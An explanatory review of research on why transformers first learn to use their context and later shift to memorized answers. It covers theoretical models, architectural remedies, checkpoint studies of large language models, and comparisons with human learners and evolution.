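*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the early rise and gradual decline of in-context learning. It also compared an ordinary deep network with one that starts shallow and gains layers during training, and with one that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Both alternatives favored in-context learning more than the ordinary network did. The looped network was much worse at in-weights learning than the grown one, which appeared to keep both abilities.

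Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, changed the architecture more radically. They first looked at how trained transformers represent the query. In networks that were good at in-weights learning, different characters formed separate clusters, but the label given in the context had little effect on the representation. In networks that were good at in-context learning, the label did shift the representation, but different characters overlapped. Few networks did both well, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of information interfere when they share one representation space.

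Their network, called CoQE, keeps them apart. One part encodes each image without seeing the others, and a transformer encodes the context. The two meet only at the end, where the network multiplies their results number by number and adds up the products:

ŷ = ⟨ω(context), φ(query)⟩

Here φ represents the query and ω represents the task. For labeling, the network stores in its weights one task vector for every character. When a character appears in the context, a new vector computed from the context temporarily replaces the stored one. The network then compares the query with all the vectors. The answer comes from the context if the query's character appears there, and from the weights otherwise.

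Separate encoding wasn't enough by itself, because the vectors computed from the context tended to become the same as the stored ones. The researchers therefore added random noise during training, and increased it as training went on. In one comparison, the network without noise scored 55% on in-context learning and almost 100% on in-weights learning, while the network with their preferred amount of noise scored 91% and 89%.

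The next table gives average accuracy over five kinds of training data after 100,000 steps. Chance on the test of in-context learning is 50%.

| Network | Weights | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.9 million | 64% | 47% |
| The same with L2 regularization | 0.9 million | 63% | 53% |
| The same with probabilistic temporary forgetting | 0.9 million | 51% | 40% |
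| Standard transformer with a larger image encoder | 2.0 million | 50% | 89% |
| CoQE | 1.0 million | 89% | 79% |
| CoQE with a larger image encoder | 2.0 million | 91% | 87% |

CoQE did worse than standard transformers on in-weights learning at a Zipf exponent of 2, where even its larger version scored 68%, against 98% for the smallest standard transformers. The comparison is also unfair to the older remedies. Chen and colleagues note that regularization may take effect only after about 10 million steps, and that the forgetting method was meant for tokens with random embeddings.

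They also adapted the idea to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by preventing the words of a question from attending to the facts given before it. They trained this version further on simple sums, then tested it on made-up sums with letters, which it could answer only from the context. It did much better than GPT-2 with ordinary further training, which often used the wrong fact.

CoQE requires single-value answers and a clear division between context and query, so it doesn't yet apply to ordinary text. Its in-context learning dipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then recovered. But training ended at 100,000 steps, a fifth of the length of the 2022 runs, which were themselves too short to reveal the decline.

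## What explains both the rise and the decline of in-context learning?

A theory of the rise and decline of in-context learning has to explain why a network first learns to use its context and why memorizing eventually replaces this strategy. Singh and colleagues built the eventual advantage of memorizing into their four-list model. Different theories attribute the rise and decline to the errors each strategy makes, how fast a network learns each one, or how complex each one is.

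### Choosing the predictor with the smaller error

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, start from the errors. (The first author is Bryan Chan, not the Stephanie Chan who led the 2022 experiments.) Their model contains two predictors. The in-weights predictor g looks only at the query and keeps a separate entry for each possible query. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to items that resemble the query. A gate α, between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

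f = α·g + (1 − α)·h

The gate α can take a different value for every input. In the ideal version, α is 1 for inputs where g has the smaller expected error on new data, and 0 elsewhere.

The error of g shrinks each time a class reappears, but the error of h can't fall below a certain level. Its attention can't become perfectly sharp, so unrelated labels always get some weight in the average.

Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the context holds eight labeled items, three of which match the query. With the sharpness that Bryan Chan and colleagues use in their illustration, a matching item gets at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of any other. The three matches then get 82% of the attention, and h gives the right label a probability of about 0.81, for a loss of 0.21. For g, a standard estimator adds 0.5 to each label's count. If the class always has the same label, g gives that label a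 probability of (n + 0.5)/(n + 5) after n examples.

| Earlier examples of the class (n) | In-weights loss | In-context loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0.212 |
| 5 | 0.598 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.212 |
| 18 | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| 19 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.212 |

The model switches from context to weights at n = 19 examples of a class. For a class that is the query in every tenth sequence, that takes about 190 sequences, and for one that is the query in every ten-thousandth, about 190,000. Between those points, the model answers common classes from its weights and rare ones from the context, as the networks trained on Zipfian data did. It always uses the context for a class that never recurs. More labels delay the switch because g has more possibilities to rule out. With 1,600 labels, the switch comes after about 3,400 examples of a class.

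Training can't measure a network's error on future data, but each training sequence is new when it arrives, so the loss on it is a fair test. Bryan Chan and colleagues show that a gate trained by an ordinary gradient method comes close to picking the predictor with the smaller total loss so far. Because that total includes g's early mistakes, the gate is slow to change. In the example, g has the smaller total only after about 82 examples.

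To test the model, they trained small two-layer transformers on ten classes, five of which supplied 90% of the queries. As they increased the number of training examples from 64 to about a million, in-context learning faded, and it faded sooner for the common classes. It declined when a comparison network that could use only its weights caught up. In-context learning lasted longer with 95 rare classes instead of five. It never faded when the inputs were much noisier, because memorized answers stayed unreliable. But every run had the same number of training steps, so the experiment varied how many different examples a network saw, not how long it trained.

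The model explains the decline better than the rise, because its analysis leaves out how hard it is to learn h. It also leaves open the case where both predictors could reach the same error, as in the 2023 experiments on bursty data. In some of their own runs of this kind, Bryan Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning lasted, or that the two kinds of learning coexisted.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

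Networks often make little progress for a long time before they learn the in-context predictor. Gautam Reddy (2023) attributed this pattern to the several nonlinear steps in the network's computation, which produce long plateaus in the loss followed by a sharp drop. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) shows how changes in only two numbers can produce a plateau and a drop.

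The training data contain K items, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. Each sequence shows N = 100 labeled items and then repeats one of them as the query, so a network can either memorize the label or look it up in the sequence. A transformer with one attention layer memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when K was well above it.

In their simplified version, a memorizing part sees only the query, an attention part sees the context, and the network adds their two scores to choose a label. The attention part has two adjustable numbers. One, β, sets how strongly attention concentrates on the item that matches the query, and the other, w, sets how much the label found there affects the answer. Early in training they grow as follows:

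dw/dt = (c₁/N)·(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the network memorizes. The quantity c₂ also depends on the memorizing part and lies between 0 and 1.

Both numbers start near zero, so they grow slowly at first, but each speeds up the other. Without the c₂ term, the equations have an exact solution, which gives the same total wait as the researchers' estimate. If β and w start at zero, then after 84% of the wait the query still gives its match less than 3% of its attention, compared with 1% if it spread its attention evenly. After 95% of the wait, the match gets about 7%, so nearly all the visible improvement comes at the very end.

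The wait is approximately

t = N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the starting value of β and t is proportional to the number of training steps. Doubling the length of the context doubles the wait, as Nguyen and Reddy confirmed by training about 100 networks at each length. Small differences in β₀ have large effects, since a network that starts at −0.5 waits about 2.7 times as long as one that starts at 0.5. The theory therefore predicts that a few networks will take far longer than the rest, and they did.

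Gibson and colleagues worked out why an induction head, which has two attention layers, forms in their Markov-chain task. Their reduced network has eight adjustable numbers besides its position preferences, but only two matter for the sudden change. One controls attention to the previous item in the first layer, and the other controls matching in the second. Chance correlations in random chains make each slightly useful without the other. For example, the next symbol is a little more likely than average to be the one just before the current symbol. These small advantages move the network slowly across the plateau until both are strong enough to work together.

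When the researchers removed the correlation that favors the first half, that half grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, if the network predicts only the last symbol, the wait grows as N/log N for a context of N symbols, so a context of 1,024 symbols takes about 3.2 times as long as one of 256. Experiments with plain gradient descent matched this prediction, but more elaborate training methods add effects that the theory leaves out. The wait has grown much more steeply on other tasks, including with a power of 2.25 in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, so no single law covers them all.

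### A race between memorizing and copying

In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorizing can stop in-context learning from ever forming. As the memorizing part improves, c₁ falls, and both β and w grow more slowly. The attention part has to be nearly formed before it slows memorizing. The two parts compete only because each removes errors the other would have learned from.

In-context learning wins the race if t is smaller than

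I_K = 2∫c₁ dt

which measures how long the network takes to memorize K items. If a network can never memorize them all, the integral is infinite and in-context learning always forms in the end. That would be a limit of capacity. But when Nguyen and Reddy measured c₁ in memorizing networks with 500 to 50,000 items, the integral was finite. Their network had room for every item and still learned in context when K was large, because memorizing took longer.

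They found that I_K grows roughly as K^0.7. Since t grows in proportion to N, the number of items at which a network switches from memorizing to in-context learning should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. When they varied K and N in the full transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41. This is strong evidence for the theory, because they had measured the 0.7 exponent on the memorizing part alone.

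The race also explains why outcomes vary near the threshold. With 9,666 items, about 250 networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned in context fairly early or never did, with few in between. Many more networks failed to learn in context when every context contained equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels. With random numbers of each, the more common label in a context is slightly more likely to be the right answer, which gives w a small push in the right direction that balanced contexts remove.

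Once w and β are large, the loss in the simplified model is approximately

L = c₃·e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is a penalty on large values of w, and c₃ starts near 1 and shrinks as the network memorizes. With λ = 0.001, the best value of w is about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, about 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01, and about 0.09 when c₃ is 0.0001. In-context learning slows further memorizing by a factor of e^(−w), or about 190 at w = 5.2, so its loss can take a very long time. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning lasts.

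This account explains the decline less convincingly than the rise. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the decline only by penalizing the attention part much more than the memorizing part. In the 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded without an added penalty, and a penalty on all the weights preserved it. They reply that a general penalty affects different circuits in ways that are hard to separate. Their model also treats the two circuits as independent, but in the 2025 experiments, in-context learning shared a layer with CIWL, the context-limited form of memorizing that replaced it.

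### Weighing fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a cognitive science approach that explains behavior as the best adaptation to the data under practical limits. It compares an ideal memorizing strategy, which assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks, with an ideal general strategy, which assumes only that the task comes from the same source as those tasks.

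In one of their settings, each task is an urn with a fixed mixture of eight kinds of ball. The network sees some draws and predicts the next. If four of ten draws were red, the general strategy predicts red with probability (4 + 1)/(10 + 8) ≈ 28%, because it adds one imaginary draw of each kind to the counts. The memorizing strategy averages the mixtures of the stored urns, weighting each by how well it fits the draws, like the memorizing solution in the regression task of Raventós and colleagues.

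In their theory, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies. The memorizing strategy's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ·N^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, not the length of the context. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that strategy is. The constants γ and a determine how quickly evidence from training accumulates. The exponent 1 − a is below 1 because networks learn less from each additional step.

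The researchers couldn't measure complexity exactly, so they estimated it for each strategy by compressing the code and data it needs and taking the size of the smallest result. The memorizing strategy needs a list of all the tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

Early in training the first term is small, and the simpler general strategy dominates. The first term then grows, and the memorizing strategy takes over when η reaches zero, at

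N* = (ΔC/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−a))

More tasks raise ΔC and lower ΔL, because a larger set of tasks more closely resembles its source. Suppose a = 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks raises ΔC by half and halves ΔL. The ratio then triples, making the wait nine times as long. The theory therefore predicts the wait grows faster than the number of tasks. If ΔL becomes tiny, the general strategy can last longer than any practical training run.

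Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on urns, on linear regression and on a labeling task modeled on Nguyen and Reddy's. They fitted only three numbers (γ, a and one that sets how heavily complexity counts) to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs. The theory closely predicted the networks' outputs, including in conditions not used for fitting, and the results held across 72 combinations of network width, context length and task size. In linear regression, the theory explained 97% of the variation on average. The wait also grew faster than the number of tasks in the urn experiments, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

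The good fit supports the form of the equation, but it doesn't show that a network compares strategies or measures their complexity. Program length may also be a poor guide to how hard a computation is for a transformer, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation. Wider networks had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more. A general preference for short programs wouldn't depend on a network's width, so the penalty must partly reflect what the network can easily represent.

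### The same trade-off in linear regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, had reached a similar formula from a different theory, which describes how the best explanation changes as a Bayesian learner collects data. After n examples, such a learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n

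Here ℓ is the solution's loss and λ, unrelated to the penalty above, measures its complexity, which is low if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Suppose the memorizing solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 50 higher. The learner favors the general solution until about n = 54,500, then switches to the memorizing one. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch comes at about n = 671,000.

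The researchers tested this on the same regression task, where ridge regression is the general solution. They trained a two-layer transformer on 1 to 32,768 tasks, and also on an unlimited supply of tasks.

| Number of training tasks | What the network did |
|---|---|
| Up to about 4 | Went straight to memorizing |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then memorized |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
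| 362 or more | Reached ridge regression and stayed |

They also estimated λ for the finished networks. The memorizing solution's complexity rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where networks began to pass through ridge regression before memorizing. This fits the theory, but the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks had memorized incompletely.

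Wurgaft and colleagues can calculate the complexity of an ideal strategy, which lets them make numerical predictions, whereas Carroll and colleagues can only estimate complexity in a trained network, so their predictions are qualitative. The formula Carroll and colleagues use describes a Bayesian learner that gathers data, and they apply it to gradient descent by analogy.

The formula also fails to explain why ridge regression never gave way to memorizing with 362 or more tasks. Because n·ℓ always outgrows λ·log n eventually, the switch should happen however many tasks there are. Carroll and colleagues suggest, without reaching a firm conclusion, that the networks may have lacked room or training time, or may have become harder to change as training went on.

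### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues partly explain the rise and decline of in-context learning with two thresholds in the number of Markov chains that a network trains on. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized without learning the general method. Between about 94 and 7,000, they learned the general method first, but it later faded. Above about 7,000, they also learned the general method, and they probably never memorize.

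Learning speed sets the first threshold. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorizing by giving the network each chain's identity raised it about tenfold. The first experiment changed neither the ideal strategies nor their complexity, so a theory based only on loss and complexity can't explain its result.

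Capacity seems to set the second threshold. The general method's duration grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the method lasts about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. The share of chains the networks had memorized gave a similar estimate of the threshold. But 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the loss was still falling slowly in networks trained on more chains, and some of them might memorize with longer training.

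So the explanations based on speed and on capacity can both be right, for different thresholds. Reddy co-authored all three studies that measured learning speeds, program lengths and these two thresholds, and their theories conflict less than they first appear to.

### Experiments that would separate the theories

One disagreement is whether a network trained on many tasks will eventually memorize them. In the theory of Wurgaft and colleagues, the wait for memorizing grows quickly with the number of tasks but is always finite as long as memorizing fits the data better. In their urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing. In Gibson and colleagues' formula, the wait becomes infinite at a particular number of chains. Training networks on slightly more than 7,000 chains for much longer would help decide between the two accounts, because if one memorized,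 the threshold would be only a very long delay.

The theories also differ about what a single network does at a boundary. The weighted-average theory predicts that it blends the two strategies, as the networks trained on 182 and 256 regression tasks seemed to do. The race theory predicts that it ends up with one or the other, as happened near Nguyen and Reddy's threshold and near 94 chains. The regression networks were close to the boundary where memorizing stops replacing the general method, while the others were close to the boundary where the general method first appears. Repeating one experiment with many random starting weights at both boundaries would show whether networks really behave differently at the two.

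An early lead matters in only some of the theories. In Bryan Chan and colleagues' algorithm, each predictor learns from its own errors whatever the gate does, so the better one eventually wins. Gibson and colleagues argue that a circuit with little influence on the answer also receives little gradient, so an early leader can stay ahead even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. A direct test would be to give the memorizing circuit a temporary head start and check whether the network ever recovers in-context learning.

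Another test is which ability appears first. A preference for simplicity predicts that the general strategy comes first, but in-weights learning came first in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026). The network learned all the common word pairs together by strengthening one component, while an induction head required strengthening three. The paper also proves that, in long contexts, repeating the relevant pair b times multiplies the gradient for in-context learning by about b. If this effect multiplies with that of memorizing, four repetitions would roughly restore the gradient in the example where memorizing had cut it to 0.28 of its former size. Both results fit a theory based on learning speed, in which either ability can come first.

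The clearest remaining test is data on which memorizing and in-context learning are equally accurate. ΔL is then zero, so complexity should favor the general strategy indefinitely. The gating model makes no prediction for this case, and Nguyen and Reddy's model predicts a decline only if the attention part is penalized. When Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the query in the context, in-context learning lasted, which agrees with the complexity theories. But they didn't measure whether the two strategies then had the same loss, so in-context learning may have lasted because the copies also made it faster to learn.

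## Do the same effects appear in large language models and in people?

Most of the networks discussed so far had a few layers and trained on tasks that researchers designed so that both strategies would work. A large language model has thousands of times more weights and trains on ordinary text. Researchers can look for the same rise and decline by testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

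### Words that BERT has never seen

The clearest decline in a real language model is in BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which learns by filling in words removed from a text. Anand and colleagues studied the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained from different random starting weights. At each saved checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to decide from the model's activations for a word whether it is a noun or an adjective. They trained the probe on ordinary sentences and then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy".

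One test swapped the two words, as in "The happy is dog", so that a word's position pointed to one answer and its identity to the other. Another replaced both words' embeddings with random numbers, so that only position could help. Accuracy on the random words rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. With swapped words, the answers shifted over time from following position to following identity.

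The researchers also compared the model's seventh layer, which has information from the whole sentence, with the embeddings, which hold only what the weights store about each word. The seventh layer's advantage shrank during training, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. This alone doesn't show that the model lost an ability, because the advantage would also shrink if the embeddings caught up. The random words are better evidence of a loss, but the probe learned only from real words, and random embeddings may resemble real ones less as training changes the real ones. The model might therefore still have represented position in a form that the probe couldn't use.

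Anand and colleagues saw the same decline in Pythia-1.4B, an open model that, like chatbots, predicts the next word. But the lost ability is narrow. A model seldom needs to work out a word's part of speech from its position, because nearly every real word has a usual one that the weights can store.

### Fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning

Bryan Chan and colleagues, who proposed the gating model, also tested a complete language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1. Fine-tuning it to memorize certain data could reduce its ability to learn in context, as their theory predicts.

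Fine-tuning a full language model for other purposes can also weaken in-context learning. When Malu and colleagues fine-tuned models to translate without examples in the context, the models became worse than the originals at using a closely matching example. But fine-tuning usually repeats a small, narrow set of data, which should favor memorizing. These results are therefore weak evidence about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model trains on trillions of words of general text.

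### What happens during pretraining

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. In their simplest task, a model was given a string of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the string again, and had to complete the string. The largest model couldn't do this after 512 training steps but had begun to by step 1,000. At the end of training, at step 143,000, it was right at least 98% of the time when the tokens were common words. It did worse with rare tokens, and the gap stopped narrowing after about 20,000 steps.

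Harder abilities took longer to develop. The models kept getting better until late in training at translating a new word after seeing a few pairs of English and foreign words. Results fluctuated more when the context contradicted what the models had stored in their weights, as when a model had to suppose that Canada and Germany had switched capitals and then name Germany's capital.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, divided in-context learning into two abilities. In task recognition, a model uses the examples only to identify the task and then answers from its weights. In task learning, it gets the answer from the examples. They measured task recognition by giving examples with random labels, and task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. They tested 17 checkpoints of each model, including Pythia models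 and several with about seven billion weights.

With correct labels, the models did best at the end of training, though performance fluctuated often. The two abilities usually peaked at different checkpoints, so at least one had often declined from its peak by the end. They also often changed in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition. But two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also move in opposite directions up to half the time, so the pattern is weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other.

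*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which copying and reasoning lead to different answers. A prompt might define one ending for "big", another for "small", and two more for "one" and "many". It shows three of the four combinations on made-up words and asks for the fourth. A model can get the right answer by combining two of the definitions, or the wrong one by copying the endings from the most similar example.

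In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the nearest example at first influenced the answer most. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training, the word in the question became more influential. Accuracy rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and at about 3.6 trillion the model could write the right form without a list of choices. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in a labeling task. The same model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens. By 630 billion, it could also find the label for the query's class when each label appeared only once. It could still do this at 3.9 trillion.

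Yang and colleagues examined sixteen sets of checkpoints, and only four ended with accuracy above the researchers' threshold. Some runs also reversed temporarily. In a 13-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, for example, influence shifted to the question early and then briefly shifted back.

None of these checkpoint studies shows a lasting, overall loss of in-context learning during the pretraining of a large model, and no other published study appears to. Such a loss could still go unnoticed. In a task with ordinary labels, such as judging whether a review is positive, accuracy can rise while a model relies less on the examples, because its weights already contain most of the answer. Tests in which the context conflicts with what the model has stored in its weights are better at detecting this change, but few studies have run them at successive points in training.

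### Why language might protect in-context learning

Repetition is probably the most important difference between language and the labeling tasks. In the 2023 experiments, each character was the query about a million times, whereas a language model usually sees most passages only once or a few times. Wang and colleagues found that the opposing changes came later in models that had trained on more data, and they suggest that a larger dataset takes longer to memorize. In one model, the opposing changes became more frequent again in the last stage of training, which reused data from an earlier stage.

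Even rare words recur often in a large training set. A word that makes up one in 100 million tokens appears about 40,000 times in four trillion tokens. In the gating model, memorizing overtakes in-context learning after about 3,400 examples if there are 1,600 possible labels. By this estimate, the long tail of rare words delays memorizing but doesn't prevent it. Rare items protect in-context learning better when they are facts found in only one document, such as the name of a character in a story.

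The difference between the tasks may reconcile the BERT result with the checkpoint studies. A word's part of speech is the same in millions of sentences, so the model can learn to store it in its weights. No weights could store the continuation of a random string, so copying remains useful however long training lasts.

Ambiguity could permanently preserve in-context learning. Anand and colleagues give the example of "green", which is usually an adjective but is a noun in "The child sat on the main green". However often a model sees such a word, its weights can store only how likely each meaning is. If a word has two equally likely meanings, the loss from relying on the weights is at least 0.69. In the earlier gating model example, relying on the context gave a loss of 0.21. Memorizing would do better than that only if one meaning were right more than about 95% of the time. This is consistent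 with Chan and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which produced more in-context learning when each character had several labels. But real contexts don't always resolve an ambiguity, so the advantage of using them would often be smaller.

The long tail may also help a model identify unusual tasks. The drawback that Azizian and Hasan found matters mainly when data are scarce, which is rare in pretraining.

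Ordinary text may still provide too little practice. Yang and colleagues continued to train SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on passages that define a term and later use it, but it kept copying the nearest example, probably because a model can predict most of such a passage without using the definition. They then replaced 3% of the training text with artificial documents that define endings and ask questions about them. After 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped preferring the copied answer and wrote the correct form 56% of the time. It did no worse on general text, but the gains didn't extend to other tests of combining rules.

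### A decisive test at scale

A decisive test would train several copies of a model with billions of weights on the same number of tokens. Some copies would see new text throughout, while others would cycle through a much smaller collection. Training would have to continue long after the loss had stopped improving quickly, because small networks lost in-context learning only after they had learned the training task almost perfectly.

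At every checkpoint, the researchers would give the models new labels for familiar categories, swap the usual labels, and insert tokens with random embeddings. They would also need the test that revealed context-constrained in-weights learning, because without it they could mistake that kind of learning for in-context learning.

If only the models that reread the same text got worse at in-context learning, repetition would be the likely cause. If the models given fresh text got worse too, fresh text would not be enough to preserve the ability. Training several models of each kind from different random weights would help separate a real decline from the fluctuations that appear in nearly every checkpoint study. The expense is a serious obstacle, since each model would require at least one full pretraining run.

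### People and transformers on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and small transformers the same kind of labeling problem. They tested 530 people, most of them online. On each trial, a person saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the answer was always three steps clockwise from its copy there. Participants could find this rule or memorize the digit for each picture.

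The first experiment had four groups of about 30 people, who each did 150 training trials. One group saw a new central picture every time. For the other three, picture frequencies followed Zipfian distributions with exponents of 1, 2 and 4. At an exponent of 2, the most common picture appeared 92 times.

The researchers then used new pictures to test whether people had found the rule. To test memory, they showed familiar pictures without a match in the ring. People who guessed would be right 10% of the time.

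| Training pictures | Learner | New pictures (in context) | Familiar pictures (in weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | People | 86% | 7% |
| All different | Transformers | About 100% | Chance |
| Very repetitive (exponent 4) | People | 17% | 97% |
| Very repetitive (exponent 4) | Transformers | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both changed strategy at an exponent of about 1. Only 4% of the people and 7% of the transformers did well on both tests, and the transformers did so at a much weaker level. The 2022 networks had shown both abilities at an exponent of 1, but here each transformer favored one or the other, even with up to ten layers. A second, preregistered sample of 120 people gave the same main results, so the evidence that repetition shifts people from the rule to memory is strong.

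The researchers then mixed the two kinds of training in random order, with half the trials using varied pictures and half using repetitive ones. This time, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both strategies.

People did better when the trials came in blocks. Two groups of 50 saw the same kinds of trials in opposite orders. Those who started with varied pictures were better at using the rule than those who started with repetitive ones, and both groups remembered familiar pictures equally well. The transformers adopted whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it as they learned the other. This loss was more abrupt than the decline in the 2023 experiments because the training data changed halfway through.

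The evidence that order helped people keep both strategies is weaker than the evidence that it helped them use the rule. The group that started with varied pictures scored higher on an index combining the two abilities (p = 0.036), but the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit with and without an effect, was 0.97, meaning they fit about equally well either way. The paper's methods section also describes the two orders in reverse, although the results and discussion agree that starting with varied pictures helped. Alternating the blocks made no significant difference.

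A further experiment with 40 people compared how people and transformers use the rule. The researchers blurred the screen so that participants had to move a small clear window over it with the mouse. People who had trained on varied pictures usually looked for the matching picture in the ring and then moved to the digit three steps away. The transformers used an induction head, which does a similar job in the opposite order, linking every digit to its picture before looking for the match.

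The transformers and the people responded to data in similar ways, but they became able to use a rule in different ways. The transformers started from random weights and trained on 640,000 sequences. The people had a lifetime's experience of finding rules and knew from the instructions that there was one to discover. For them, both strategies were forms of learning within a lifetime. The experiment also doesn't test whether people eventually stop using a rule that still works, since nobody practiced for more than 150 trials. To test that, researchers could have people practice with the same pictures for weeks, then change the digits in the ring to see whether they still followed the rule.

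## How far does the comparison between evolution and training hold?

Several researchers have compared the training of neural networks with evolution. Wang's nested scales of learning are one example, and Lange and Sprekeler presented their bandit work as extending the findings of Stephens and Dunlap. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that AI training seems so unlike human learning because human learning is the wrong comparison. Chan and colleagues suggested a rival comparison within a single brain, likening the weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually from a lot of experience, and the context to the hippocampus, which holds recent associations.

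Ku and colleagues took the comparison between evolution and training furthest, with experiments on the stability of labels and the reliability of the context. They claim only that evolution and training respond similarly to how predictable their surroundings are, not that the mechanisms match. They don't use the reliability-and-certainty rule. Applying that rule to training requires combining experiments that had other purposes, so the results are inferences rather than published tests.

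### Matching the variables

| Training data | Biological counterpart | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness | Persistence within a life | Same direction, but burstiness is about whether a situation recurs |
| One permanent label per character | Certainty p = 1 | The weights win in the end, but often not at first |
| Several labels per character | Lower p | Same direction |
| Many rare characters | Too many situations to inherit | Same direction, probably for a different reason |
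| Longer context | Longer life | Opposite direction in the labeling tasks |

Stephens's persistence within a life combines two things that the training experiments separate. The animal must meet the same situation again, and the best response must still be the same when it does. Chan and colleagues varied the first and Ku and colleagues the second. If B is the share of sequences in which the query's character appears in the context, r the chance that its label there is right, and g the chance of a lucky guess, the context gives the right answer with probability

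q = Br + (1 − B)g

A context that contains a match in 90% of sequences and always labels it correctly has about the same q as one that always contains a match but mislabels it 10% of the time. The rule treats the two cases alike, but a network may not. It can detect that a match is missing and use its weights instead, but it can't tell a wrong label from a right one by looking at it. Lowering r should therefore weaken in-context learning more than lowering B by the same amount, which would be easy to test.

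The match between many rare characters and environmental complexity is weaker than it looks. Dridi and Lehmann give the exact condition under which learning can spread among animals that inherit all m of the responses they can store:

P·[N − (m − 1)]·(π_L − π_U) > π_C − π_U

N is the number of stimuli, P is the chance of meeting the same stimulus twice in a row, and π_C, π_L and π_U are the payoffs of an inherited response, a learned one and a guess. The left side is what an animal gains by using one slot for learning, and the right side is what it loses by giving up one inherited response. If m equals N, the animal can store a response to every stimulus. The bracket is then 1 and the condition can't hold, so the animal should never learn.

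Transformers can store all the labels in these tasks. The labels of 1,600 characters amount to about 17,000 bits, or two kilobytes, and the 2022 transformer had about 831,000 weights. It also had to recognize the characters, but longer runs show that networks of this kind can memorize the labels. Early in training, they have not had time to do so. The condition therefore makes more sense for a transformer if m is the number of labels it has stored so far, which starts at zero and grows. With P = 0.9 and payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0, learning is worth a slot as long as even one label is missing.

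The number of tasks may be a proxy for the shape of their distribution. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* kept the number of regression tasks the same but smoothed out the finer irregularities in their distribution, bringing it closer to a bell curve. The transformers then took much longer to memorize. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how closely the training tasks follow the bell curve, not on how many there are. Dridi and Lehmann's model has no such variable, because its stimuli have nothing in common.

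The comparison is weakest for context length, which corresponds to lifespan. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, doubling the context length multiplied the number of items needed before training favored in-context learning by about 2.7. In the bandits, a longer life favors learning, because the agent has more pulls in which to use what it has found out. A labeling sequence has only one query whatever its length, so a longer sequence gives the network more examples to search through but no more chances to use them. Ordinary language-model training is closer to the bandits because its loss counts every token, so a name that appears in the first paragraph of an article may help with a dozen later predictions.

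### The certainty rule on transformer tasks

Under the rule, selection favors learning when V(q − p) > c. For a transformer, p is how often the stored answer is right, and q is how often the context is right.

| Training data | p | q | The rule favors | What networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent labels, every sequence bursty | 1 | 1 | Whichever costs less | Used the context, then their weights |
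| Permanent labels, 90% bursty | 1 | 0.9 | Weights | Learned strongly in context during the first 500,000 steps |
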